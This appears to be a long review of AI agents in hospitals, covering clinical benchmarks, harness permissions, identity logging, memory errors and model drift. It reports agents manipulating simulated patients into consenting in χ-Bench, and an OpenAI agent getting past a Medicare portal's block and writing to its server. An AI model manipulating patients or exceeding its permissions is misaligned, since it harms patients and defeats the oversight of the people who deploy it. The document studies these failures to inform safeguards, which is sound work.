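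That score is out of date. A second version of the test added better instructions, built-in calculation tools and a memory that adds advice after each failure. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached 91% on this version. Much of the gain probably came from these changes rather than the model, and a memory of past failures is especially helpful when there are only ten kinds of task.

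Most of these tasks only retrieve information. Of the 255 that Zhan and colleagues used for testing, 60 require a change to the record. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that MedAgentBench never makes the change. The software checks that the agent's request is in a readable format and then reports success. In their runs, the agents sent 189 requests for services such as tests and referrals, and none were in the record system afterwards. A high score therefore shows that an agent can write an order that looks right, but the record system might still reject it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) tests only whether an agent can answer questions by retrieving information from the record.

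Three tests from 2026 are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks adapted from written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The agent reads the record, decides what to do, places the orders and writes the note, which takes 27 tool calls on average. Graders then check whether the orders are in the record. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates prior authorisation, insurers' reviews of requests, and care management, and gives the agent a handbook of 1,290 documents to follow. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole visits, with a language model playing the patient.

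| Test | Built by | Tasks | Best score on one run | Right on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicianBench | Liu and colleagues | 100 consultations | 46.3% (GPT-5.5) | 28.0% |
| χ-Bench | Chen and colleagues | 75 office and care-management tasks | 28.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 18.7% |
| KlinikeBench | Fang and colleagues | 333 visits | 29.4% (Claude Opus 5) | One run only |

The first two tests date from May 2026, and newer models have come out since. KlinikeBench includes some of them, and GPT-6 Astra met every requirement in 24.3% of its tasks.

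An agent gets no credit for a task unless it meets every requirement, so GPT-5.5's score of 46% does not mean that it mistreats more than half of its patients. Liu and colleagues found that the two best models rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion and more often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task and had a 46% success rate. If calls failed independently, that rate would imply that about 98% of them went right, so the figure in the simple model is realistic. But the results of repeated runs of the same task were not independent. If every task had a 46% chance of success on each run, GPT-5.5 should have completed about 10% of tasks in all three runs, but it completed 28%. It solves some tasks reliably and others almost never. A hospital could use this pattern to give an agent only the kinds of work it repeatedly gets right.

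More steps also went with better results. Claude Opus 4.7 made only 16 calls per task and succeeded 29% of the time. Liu and colleagues attributed much of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 to looking further into the record. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a test on invented patient records, gives similar evidence. On one measure, GPT 5.3 scored 0.84 out of 1 when it fetched the evidence itself and 0.66 when it received the full context and worked through the same kind of loop.

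Agents are better at finding information than at using it. *Synthetic Hospital* found that their ability to locate evidence in the chart was more mature than their ability to diagnose or synthesise. In PhysicianBench, 10% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints were failures to retrieve data and 19% were failures to carry out an action, although these shares depend partly on how many checkpoints there are of each kind. Typically, when the agent failed to act, it had written the correct order in its note but never placed it. In a hospital, that could be worse than forgetting the order, because the next doctor to read the note will assume the order was placed.

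Agents also perform worse in long sessions. Chen and colleagues gave two agents all 25 tasks of one type in a single session, as a hospital might give an agent its morning queue. The average score fell from about 23% to 3.8%. In the sessions they inspected, the agents typically had 21 cases open at once and finished few of them. Running out of context does not fully explain this, because Claude Opus 4.7 could fit the whole session in its context window and did about as badly. A hospital can avoid much of the problem by starting a new session for each patient.

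MUSC Health reports that agents complete 40% of its prior authorisations without human involvement, a higher rate than the 29% that the best agent in χ-Bench managed on such tasks. But Chen and colleagues selected long tasks, whereas a hospital can let an agent finish the easy requests and send the rest to staff. MUSC's figure also counts all completed requests, including any that were wrong.

### What a time horizon measures

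METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, publishes the best-known estimates of how long a task a model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March 2026 it corrected its modelling, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

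A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails half of tasks that long, so it can't be depended on for 12 hours of work. If the risk of failure were constant over time, its horizon would be just under four hours at 80% success and about ten minutes at 99%. METR's direct estimates of 80% horizons have tended to be shorter than this rule predicts, so four hours is probably too high.

The tasks are also mainly software tasks, not clinical ones. Software often comes with tests that reveal the agent's mistakes, and a programmer can usually undo a bad change. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, but its first-place score on χ-Bench was 28%, on tasks that take a person 21 steps on average. Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability to do long coding tasks does not carry over well to health-care work. The comparison is rough, because the two tests use different harnesses and scoring,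 but a hospital should not use METR's figures to decide how long an agent may work unattended.

### Evidence from real patients

There is very little evidence about AI agents beyond simulations, which can't show whether patients do better. Most of the studies that Njei and colleagues reviewed, from searches up to December 2025, tested agents in simulations or laboratories, and a few were clinical pilots. The studies usually measured efficiency or diagnostic accuracy, and rarely safety or patient outcomes.

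*AI agents in clinical practice* (Xu, Ko and Kvedar, 2026) grades the evidence for 29 systems. The lowest grade, E0, means no peer-reviewed evaluation. E1 means an early test by observation or simulation, E2 requires a prospective study in a clinical workflow, and E3 requires a randomised trial or something close to it, with outcomes that matter to patients. Twenty of the systems are at E0 and nine at E1, so the paper includes no prospective trial with reported results. Its list of agents is also broad, and includes AgentClinic, a simulation that other researchers use as a test.

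The most ambitious recent study, also a simulation, tested MIRA, an agent that takes histories, orders and interprets tests, and draws up treatment plans in a sandboxed record system. Its developers, writing in *Nature*, called for validation in real care before anyone used such a system in practice. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), who both work for health-software companies, describe the work in *Agentic AI in Healthcare* and conclude that agents have so far demonstrated capability but not reliability.

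Baydili and colleagues want independent, prospective studies that enrol representative patients one after another, because high accuracy on past cases does not show that a system is useful. Such a trial of the potassium agent would be fairly ordinary. A health system could randomly assign some clinics to use the agent and leave the others with their usual follow-up. It could then count the days until each repeat test, the admissions for dangerous potassium levels, and the heart drugs that doctors paused because of a damaged sample.

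Busy clinics miss results too, so an agent that handles 90% of them properly might be an improvement on usual care. Benchmarks rarely show whether it is. Chen and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge that they still lack a strong human baseline for all their tasks.

### Right answers by unsafe routes

An agent can also reach the right answer in a way that would be dangerous with the next patient. In Fang and colleagues' KlinikeBench, Claude Opus 5 gave the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of visits but completed all the required actions, such as examinations and tests, in only 44.1%. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the figures were 84.4% and 8.7%. An agent that guesses the common disease will usually be right, but it will eventually miss a rare one that a skipped test was meant to detect. The clinicians who wrote each case decided which actions were required, and a good doctor might reasonably skip some of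 them. Even so, a score for diagnosis alone would have hidden the omissions.

In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a test with simulated primary care patients, frontier models with high diagnostic accuracy broke safety constraints in more than half of the high-risk cases. In χ-Bench, Chen and colleagues found 337 failed runs in which an agent obtained consent improperly. A simulated patient declined a care programme, and the agent kept reframing the offer until the patient agreed. Anyone who checked only the outcome would have counted this as a successful enrolment.

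An agent can receive the same score on every run of a task even when its actions differ. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs. With one small model, at a setting that allows some randomness, the set of orders varied between runs in all 43 tasks where the model ordered anything. In 28 of them, the differences included the dose, the recorded value or the substance to measure. For 22 of the 43, the benchmark returned "fail" every time. The model had only 8 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, so these rates are weak evidence about frontier models, but the benchmark's failure to register such differences would affect any model.

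A single success rate also gives a failed chart search the same weight as a wrong order. The agent loses a few seconds on a failed search and can repeat it, but a message that frightens a patient into stopping her heart drug cannot be taken back once she has read it. The 80% repair rate in the simple model therefore makes sense only for steps that someone can still undo, and irreversible steps need a separate score.

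Zhan and colleagues score each run on whether the answer was right, whether the agent made the required change, and whether it made any forbidden change. They also built MedGuard, software that checks what the tools return and whether an uncertain order went through. On one set of tasks, MedGuard raised the overall success rate of a model called Ministral by about 23 percentage points. But of the 504 runs that required an action, the number that left the record in an unsafe state rose from 172 to 307. With another model, Qwen3.5, on a different set of tasks, unsafe states fell from 12 to none, partly because the agent got less done, with successful runs dropping from 481 to 297 out of 732.

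Trying to recover from an error can itself cause harm. Zhan and colleagues simulated orders that went through but whose confirmation was lost, so the agent saw only a timeout. When one model's harness simply retried the order, it created 51 duplicates in 60 runs. Repeating a blood test is a nuisance, but a second dose of potassium could kill someone. With MedGuard there were no duplicates in the same 60 runs, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. A hospital would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without an irreversible error to show with 95% confidence that such errors happen less than once in a thousand trials.

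## Tools: what an agent can read and change in a hospital's systems

An agent's mistakes stay in the text it writes unless it acts on them through a tool. How much damage they do therefore depends on which tools the hospital gives the agent and what it allows the agent to do with them.

### One tool call, from request to record

To order the repeat blood test, the model writes a request that includes the name of the test-ordering tool, the patient's number, the test, its urgency and a reason. Writing this request does not itself change anything in the hospital.

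The harness checks that the request is complete. It then checks that the agent may order tests, that potassium is on its list of permitted tests, and that the patient is the one whose result started the task. If any of these permission checks fails, the harness sends back a refusal, and the model has to continue from there.

If the request passes, the harness attaches an access token, a temporary electronic pass that identifies the sender and lists what the sender may do. In a careful design, the model never receives the token, so the model can't copy it into a note or a message. The harness then sends the order to the patient record, often in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) format, a standard for exchanging data such as laboratory results and orders between health-care programs. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (Dhar, Singh and Manikonda, 2026)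 points out that such standards have not removed local differences in how hospitals record data. A tool that works in one hospital may therefore misread a field in another.

The record system checks the token, files the order, adds an entry to its audit log and returns an order number, which the harness passes to the model as text. Ideally, the harness also looks up the order to confirm that it exists. In Zhan and colleagues' simulation, a retry after a timeout created a second order. To prevent this, the harness can give each request a reference number.

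A hospital can also write "never order drugs" into the model's instructions. The model will usually comply, but the instruction can't block the call if it doesn't. Any limit that matters for safety belongs in the harness or the record system, preferably both, because they catch different errors. FHIR uses the same kind of request for a blood test, a scan and a referral, so a token that allows one may well allow the others. The harness therefore has to restrict the agent to ordering potassium tests. The record system's own check still helps if the harness has a bug.

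### Reading, drafting, queuing and executing

| What the agent may do | In the potassium example | If the call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Fetch the drug list and kidney function | The agent opens data it has no reason to see, or works from the wrong data |
| Draft | Write a message and leave it for staff to send | Someone may send it without reading it properly |
| Queue for signature | Propose a pause in spironolactone | A busy doctor may sign it |
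| Execute | Order the repeat test and book the visit | The error takes effect at once |

Write access is permission to change a record or trigger an action, not just to read. An agent needs it even to save a draft in the record, so when a vendor says an agent has write access, the hospital still doesn't know which actions need a signature before they take effect.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, proposes controls for each kind of action. An agent could read data without approval and submit low-risk prior authorisations without a review of each one. A clinician would have to approve every patient message, drug-list change and clinical order. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry-led advisory body, similarly advises that agents should recommend sensitive actions, such as changes to drugs or orders, and leave people to carry them out,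 according to a summary by Imprivata (2026), which sells access-control products to hospitals.

The guide's rules would not let the potassium agent order the repeat test and message the patient by itself. Requiring a signature is easy to defend for drug orders but harder for a repeat potassium test, because if a reading of 5.9 is real, waiting over a weekend for a signature could be dangerous. "Clinical order" is too broad a category for a hospital to cover with one rule.

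Products can also move from one row of the table to another as they gain functions. According to the guide, Epic's charting tool with Art can already query clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance, as well as draft notes. A clinician still decides whether to place the orders.

An agent's read access deserves more care than it usually gets. The guide's table calls for only summary-level logs of what an agent reads, but its text says that an agent's query should leave the same log entry as a clinician's. The second standard is right, because if the log showed only that the potassium agent "read laboratory data", nobody could discover later that it never requested the comment about the damaged sample. Text that an agent reads can also mislead it into wrong actions, so an agent that reads widely needs tighter limits on what it can execute.

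### Whose name goes in the log

An agent needs an identity to access the patient record. The hospital can give it its own account, often called a service account, or let it act under a clinician's identity.

Many American hospitals let agents act under a clinician's identity. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports figures from an Imprivata survey of 250 health-care leaders, published in September 2026. In clinical workflows, 35% of the organisations ran agents under a clinician's delegated identity, 46% used a mixture of delegated identities and service accounts, and 16% used service accounts alone.

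Suppose the potassium agent uses Dr Osei's login. She opens about 30 charts a day and the agent opens another 300, and the log records all 330 under her name. After a wrong order, the hospital can't tell from the log whether she or the agent placed it, which makes it harder to decide who is liable. Hospitals also look for unusual patterns of access to catch staff who read the charts of neighbours or celebrities, and the agent's activity could make this check useless for her account. Her login also allows prescribing and amending notes, so the agent gains powers its job doesn't require. If something goes wrong at night, the hospital may have to lock her out to stop the agent.

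A delegated token can instead name both the agent and the doctor it acts for, and the log can record both. Because "delegated identity" could mean either this or a plain shared login, the 35% figure doesn't show how many arrangements are bad.

A separate account that serves every clinic can often open every patient's chart, and a test ordered through it still needs a responsible clinician. It is probably best to give the agent an account that only it uses and to name the responsible clinician on each action.

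Some hospitals seem to be moving that way. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* covers a survey by Semperis, another identity-security company, in which about 66% of health-care respondents said their organisations register, authenticate and authorise AI identities. Nearly half said they do so separately from human ones. These figures are compatible with Imprivata's, because a hospital may register an agent and still let it work through a doctor's account.

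Long before hospitals had agents, their audit trails did not always show who had used a system. Imprivata's *Authentication Issues Cost Frontline Organizations Thousands of Working Hours Each Year* (2026) describes a survey of 700 IT and security decision-makers in health care, manufacturing and other industries. A third had seen frontline workers share credentials, and only 40% were very confident that they could trace access to the right person. Agents can make this problem worse, because an agent using a borrowed login can produce thousands of misattributed entries before anyone notices, while a nurse using a colleague's login opens one chart at a time.

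### Limits that narrow the damage

Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. The potassium agent needs to read laboratory results, drug lists and kidney function, and to order one kind of test. It doesn't need to read psychiatric notes or edit the drug list. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* observes that many commercial tools request broad access at installation because that simplifies integration, and advises hospitals to negotiate this access before buying.

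SMART on FHIR, an authorisation framework for programs that use the FHIR standard, lets a hospital restrict an agent to certain kinds of data, certain patients and a certain session. This protection depends on the hospital asking for narrow permissions and the record system enforcing them, so the guide's claim that the framework "physically prevents" access outside those limits is too strong. Many older clinical systems cannot use the framework because their makers did not design them for agents or modern connections.

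Access should also end when the reason for it ends. Brinsa describes an AI note-taker that joined a video meeting about liver patients at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. No hacking was involved. The note-taker joined through the calendar of a physician who had left fifteen months earlier but was still on the recurring invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the result to 65 people, twelve of whom no longer worked there. The note-taker could only listen and send email, but an agent with the same forgotten access might place orders.

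Short-lived tokens limit an agent's access only if something also stops their renewal. An agent that wakes every fifteen minutes needs a fresh token each time, and a harness that can renew tokens indefinitely has permanent access in practice. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes tool permissions that outlast their original use, and proposes cancelling each agent's credentials when it is retired. The paper's approach reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance, but this was in simulated hospitals with assumed event and detection rates, so the figures are not evidence about real hospitals. Cancelling a retired agent's credentials is reasonable even without such evidence.

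Limits on quantity work even when nobody understands what went wrong. The guide identifies the delay between an action and its discovery as the key safety variable, and a daily cap limits how much the agent can do during that delay. If the potassium agent may order at most 40 tests a day and staff find a fault after three days, it has placed at most 120 wrong orders. Similarly, if the hospital later let the agent adjust potassium supplements, the harness could refuse any dose above a fixed amount, however persuasive the model's stated reason. An agent that buys supplies could have a spending limit.

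A cap can also block tests that patients need. If an agent can order only 40 repeat tests a day and the laboratory reports 70 high results, 30 patients would get no repeat test unless staff take over the remaining cases. When a high result would be dangerous if correct, the harness should hand those cases to a person as soon as the agent reaches its limit.

The guide warns about agents that act on stale data, and an action waiting in a queue can also become outdated. If the proposal to pause spironolactone waits until Monday, the patient may have been admitted to hospital on Saturday and put on a new set of drugs. The harness can make proposals expire, or fetch the latest results again just before an action takes effect.

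Staff need logs to reconstruct a wrong action, though logs can't prevent one. The guide says each entry should show which agent acted, for which patient, on what data, when and with what result. Roberts and Kowalczyk add that much of the supervision has to be done through the logs, because an agent works faster than anyone can watch. They say almost every certified record system already logs who opened which record, but hospitals now need the whole sequence of steps. An agent that handles 200 results a day, at a dozen turns each, would generate about 2,400 entries, so staff will have to sample them and set alerts for odd patterns. Refused calls are especially worth logging, because if an agent keeps requesting a tool it isn't allowed to use, either its permissions or its plan is wrong.

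### What US privacy law requires

The main federal law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, or HIPAA. Its Security Rule applies to hospitals and to companies that handle patient data for them, including many agent vendors. As Dhar and colleagues summarise it, the rule requires risk analysis, access controls, audit logs, authentication, and protection of data against improper changes and during transmission. It also requires a unique name or number for each user, and its definition of a user covers entities as well as people, which is hard to reconcile with an agent using a doctor's login.

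The rule is technology-neutral, and Prakash and colleagues note that it prescribes no controls specific to agents. A hospital therefore has to work out how each duty applies to software that takes actions. Automatic logoff, for example, protects a screen when a nurse walks away from it. The sensible equivalent for an agent is to end its access when the task ends, but the rule does not specify this.

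Privacy law also addresses only part of the danger, because it deals mainly with who may see or alter patient data. If the potassium agent has permission to order tests and orders a pointless one, it has probably broken no access rule.

Voluntary guidance fills some of the gap. Imprivata (2026) reports that the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends treating agents as a new category of insider, with managed credentials, a baseline of normal behaviour and limited access to the patient record. The comparison is useful because hospitals already assume that some people with valid logins will misuse them or make mistakes.

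### The Imprivata survey

The claim that hospitals are falling behind in governing agents rests largely on one survey, which Hughes (2026) covered for Healthcare Dive in *Healthcare’s agentic AI boom is outpacing governance*. The research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 250 leaders in the United States responsible for identity security or AI strategy. It asked whether their organisations used agents, how agents got accounts and permissions, how often anyone skipped IT approval, and how much control the leaders thought they had.

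*Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that staff at 72% of organisations deployed AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least occasionally. Agents were live at 28% of organisations and in pilots at another 44%. Of the leaders, 86% were confident that they could fully control agents' actions, but only 17% thought their existing identity systems were sufficient without changes.

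Imprivata has an interest in that last figure because in March 2026 it launched a product that manages the identities of AI agents in hospitals (Imprivata, 2026). Brinsa notes that the survey report ends with a sales pitch. He also found no fieldwork dates, recruitment details, response rate or question wording in the report's methodology.

TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* applies the 72% figure to agents, but Brinsa points out that the question covered any AI tool and asked whether deployment without IT approval happened at least occasionally. A hospital where one department once installed a note-taker without approval would count. The figure shows only that people in most of these organisations sometimes bypass the approval process.

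Respondents also estimated that agents were involved in 33% of clinical workflows. If that average covers all respondents, the 72% of organisations with live or pilot agents would have to be using them in almost half of their clinical workflows, which is very hard to reconcile with what hospitals such as Northwestern and Mass General Brigham report. Many respondents were probably counting ordinary AI tools. The figure of 28% for organisations with live agents looks equally unreliable, given that the Microsoft survey found 3%. It also differs from the 52.7% in Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), which surveyed a hand-picked panel of 182 health-care operators.

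The 86% and 17% figures don't necessarily conflict, because a leader can feel in control of three agents today and still think the identity system needs work before there are thirty. TechTarget reports that 48% called their current approach mostly sufficient but in need of adaptation. A single survey also can't show that adoption is "outpacing" governance, since that would require measuring each at least twice. The figures on whose identity the agents use are probably the most informative, because they concern how respondents' own systems work and depend less on guesses about shares of workflows.

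### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. The portal blocked the agent's request, and the agent found a way around the restriction. According to Brinsa, the agency that runs the portal said the agent also wrote records to an internal server.

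The portal belonged to the government, not a hospital, and Australia's deputy prime minister said it held aggregated statistics. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed the breach.

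The case is good evidence that a refusal does not always stop an agent. Nobody had told this one to break in, and Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer". The case also shows that a breach by an agent can go unnoticed for weeks. The portal's owner learned of this one only from OpenAI.

It is much weaker evidence of how often a hospital's own agent would do such a thing. OpenAI's agent was in training, came from outside and had enough freedom to look for another route. The potassium agent has a short list of tools, and when the harness refuses a call, it has few other ways in. That protection weakens if the hospital also gives it a web browser or lets it write and run its own code, since either can give it a way in that isn't on the list of permissions. A hospital's public websites and patient portals face the same risk as the Australian portal, because other people's agents can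 visit them whether or not the hospital has approved any of its own.

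## Memory and updates: agents that change after approval

Strict permissions limit what an agent can do, but its behaviour can still change over time, which Liao and Blumenthal-Barby call dynamism. The potassium agent could have the same tools in December as in June and still handle the same result differently, because it has stored thousands of notes since June or the vendor has replaced the model.

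### Four things called memory

A hospital that asks a vendor what its agent remembers could get four different answers.

| Memory | What goes in | What comes back | Who can inspect or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | Instructions, the potassium result and the tools' replies so far | All of it, on every turn | IT staff can inspect it if the harness logs it; it disappears when the session ends |
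| Session notes | Interim findings, such as "kidney function normal" | Whatever the harness adds to the next turn | IT staff or the vendor; the harness can delete them when the task ends |
| Persistent store | A note that her potassium rose on spironolactone | The few entries that a search ranks as most relevant | Whoever runs the store, often the vendor; her doctor may have no way to see it |
| Patient record | The test order, the message and any note in the chart | Whatever the agent requests | Clinicians can read and correct it, and the patient can read much of it; the old version stays on file |

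The persistent store needs the most attention, because it lasts as long as the chart but few people look at it. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of such systems, explains that either fixed rules or a trained component controls what an agent stores and when it recalls it. A hospital can read a fixed rule such as "store only confirmed results" before it approves the agent, but it is much harder to predict what a trained component will keep.

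Kantor lists memory files among the texts that a harness inserts into the model's context to shape its behaviour. If an agent can edit such a file, the notes it writes there can work much like instructions. Deleting a bad note doesn't undo what the agent has already written in the chart because of it.

### An outdated fact that keeps returning

Suppose the patient's repeat test shows a normal potassium of 4.4. The first sample was damaged, and spironolactone did not cause the high reading. But the note in the persistent store still lists the drug as the cause. Six months later her potassium is 5.2, and the agent retrieves the note and again proposes that her doctor pause the spironolactone. If the doctor refuses and nobody corrects the store, the agent will retrieve the same note next time.

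*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on the real, de-identified records of 91 patients, covering an average of almost six years each. Outdated information was the largest source of error for seven of the eight. One system, MDAgents, answered 86% of the questions correctly, and outdated information caused 80% of its errors, so about 11% of its answers were wrong for this reason. In one case, the latest result of a clotting test was 38.6 seconds, but three systems returned 102.8, an earlier result from the same hospital stay. A doctor who relied on the earlier value might wrongly cut the dose of a blood thinner.

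Overwriting old facts can destroy the history that explains a treatment. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that instead keeps current and superseded facts in separate parts of the store. The potassium agent would store 4.4 as the current value and 5.9 as history, and would retrieve the older value only for questions that need it. With the same amount of evidence for each system, the design did significantly better in six comparisons with other systems and significantly worse in none.

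Patients' own accounts complicate memory updates. If a patient tells the agent that she stopped taking spironolactone two weeks ago, a general-purpose memory system would replace the older fact with her statement. Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, consider this unsafe because patients misremember, but they also note that the record is often out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, ranks the chart above what the patient recalls. That ranking is too simple for a drug list, because the chart shows what a doctor prescribed and only the patient knows what she took. It is safer to keep both versions and flag the disagreement, as Pugh and colleagues' system does.

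### One patient's information in another's case

A memory store shared by several clinics can carry information from one case into another. Suppose a kidney specialist tells the potassium agent that 5.5 is acceptable for her dialysis patients, and the agent stores the number without the restriction. It might then ignore a reading of 5.4 in the heart failure clinic. In a worse version, the agent files a note about one patient's damaged samples under another patient's name, and later dismisses the second patient's dangerously high reading.

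Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured a problem like the kidney specialist's. Their agent answers questions about a hospital database by writing code, and it keeps earlier questions and solutions in a memory that all its users share. If one user explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, a later user who means the calendar year can get the wrong count. Such harmless instructions caused failures in 60% of later runs on one database and 71% on another, although the agent had completed every one of those tasks without them. On the second database, 98% of the failures were wrong answers rather than missing ones, so the user had no warning.

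These rates are high partly because the researchers chose instructions that would cause errors and paired them with related questions, so the rates don't measure how often this would happen in a hospital. Software that removed users' personal conventions from the text before storing it lowered the rates only to 41% and 33%, mainly because the conventions survived in the stored code.

None of this involved one patient's medical facts appearing in another's case, so that risk is inferred. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) rates it as "possible" with "moderate" impact, but these ratings are based on judgement rather than counts. "Moderate" seems too low for an agent that can act on the wrong patient's history without a signature.

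*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers simulated 20 patients with chronic diseases, each with about 100 consultations, then added about 200 more per patient, made up of general health questions and questions the patient asked on behalf of relatives. Average accuracy fell for all 13 memory methods, by between 1 and 16 percentage points. The test doesn't show how much of the fall came from confusing patients with their relatives and how much from the amount of added material. For the methods the researchers checked, between 60% and 92% of wrong answers were confident ones where the system should have abstained.

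The best protection is a harness that keeps a separate store for each patient and blocks searches across them. But the agent then can't apply what it learns from one patient's case to another's, such as that samples from a certain clinic often arrive damaged. A hospital could keep such general lessons in a shared store and have staff approve each entry.

### A guess that returns as evidence

Suppose the potassium agent also files a note in the patient's chart that reads "possible high potassium due to spironolactone". A drafting system includes the note in its summary of her next visit, and a busy doctor signs the summary. A year later the agent searches her record and finds two entries that attribute high potassium to the drug, one of them signed by a doctor, but both come from the agent's own guess about a damaged sample.

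Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested one pass through this loop with the records of 300 hospital admissions. They had a model add an unconfirmed diagnosis to a note, worded as a possibility, and then had other models summarise the stay. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 25% of summaries when the added condition often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it does not. Five other models repeated it in about 3% to 31% of summaries. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

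The models turned a possibility into a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of cases, so there is little evidence so far for this most alarming form of the failure. But the experiment covered only one round of copying, and a possible diagnosis can do harm just by being repeated. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those reappeared, and five of the seven seemed likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. These numbers are small, and the researchers created the errors themselves in records that predate AI documentation.

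AI-written text can also make later summaries less accurate when it contains no planted error. When AI summaries made up half of a record, the next model's summary was rated about half a point lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when copied human text took up the same space. Having a model reword the human notes made no measurable difference to how closely the next summary matched the doctor's, so the problem seems to be the AI summaries' content rather than their style.

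A hospital can reduce this risk by having the harness label every entry an agent writes and record whether a person confirmed it. The agent could then exclude its own unconfirmed guesses when it looks for evidence. The labels would also help with a slower problem. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes how AI-written records become training data for later medical models.

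### How much of the risk is measured

Memory can also make an agent much more accurate. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on 2,392 questions about patient records. With a fixed set of 100 worked examples, it answered 17% correctly. When it stored everything it did, accuracy fell to 13%, because it tended to copy earlier solutions to similar questions, including wrong ones. When it stored only correct solutions, accuracy rose to 39%.

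The model was small and is now old, so the differences between the results matter more than the absolute numbers. The researchers also picked out the correct solutions using an answer key, which a hospital wouldn't have. But a rough check by another language model still gave 31%, so checking what goes into memory seems well worth the effort.

The evidence on real agents is thin. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, the systematic review from November 2026, included 58 sources but classed only 12 as core evidence on agents. Another 24 covered neighbouring systems such as chatbots and risk scores, and 22 covered governance, law or ethics. A system needed only one agentic capability to count as core, so not all 12 are studies of persistent memory. The review concludes that memory and other agentic features "may amplify" errors and privacy risks, which is about as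 strong a claim as the evidence allows. Its search ended in June 2025, before most of the experiments above. Those experiments used simulated patients, old records or other benchmarks, so they show how memory fails but not how often it harms patients.

### When the model, the instructions or the patients change

An agent with no persistent memory can also change, because the vendor may replace its model, sometimes without changing the model's name. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* uses the term "service drift" for changes in behaviour caused by a provider's unannounced updates.

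Small edits to the harness can also change how an agent behaves. If someone adds a line telling the potassium agent to keep its messages reassuring, more patients may skip the repeat test. A new tool gives the agent another option at every step, so going from ten tools to eleven roughly triples the number of possible sequences of calls over twelve turns.

Other changes come from the hospital. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, separates vendors' updates from local changes such as a new analyser, different reference ranges or a different mix of patients. If a new analyser reads potassium 0.2 higher than the old one, more patients will cross the limit of 5.0 and the agent will order more tests, even if its model is frozen.

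Several researchers have measured changes between versions of a model:

- The most relevant case is a test of GPT-4 on telephone interviews with patients after treatment, where the model had to decide which medical outcomes had occurred. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports that its agreement with the reference decisions, its sensitivity and its specificity all differed significantly between September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025. A significant difference isn't necessarily a large one, but a hospital that had approved "GPT-4" for this job would have been running something other than what it tested.
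- The most dramatic drop was on a task with no clinical content. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites a fall in GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, with shifts on medical exam questions as well.
- *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* found different results for releases of Claude 3.5 from July and October 2024. It also mentions the update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable in ChatGPT, a fault that never affected the version developers build on.

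Updates often improve performance and sometimes leave it unchanged. Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, report that newer versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek scored about the same as older ones on the Chinese medical licensing exam. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, later models generally scored higher, but scores varied so much that a model's release date was a poor guide to its performance. A hospital that refused all updates would miss these improvements, so the sensible policy is to freeze the current version and test the new one before switching.

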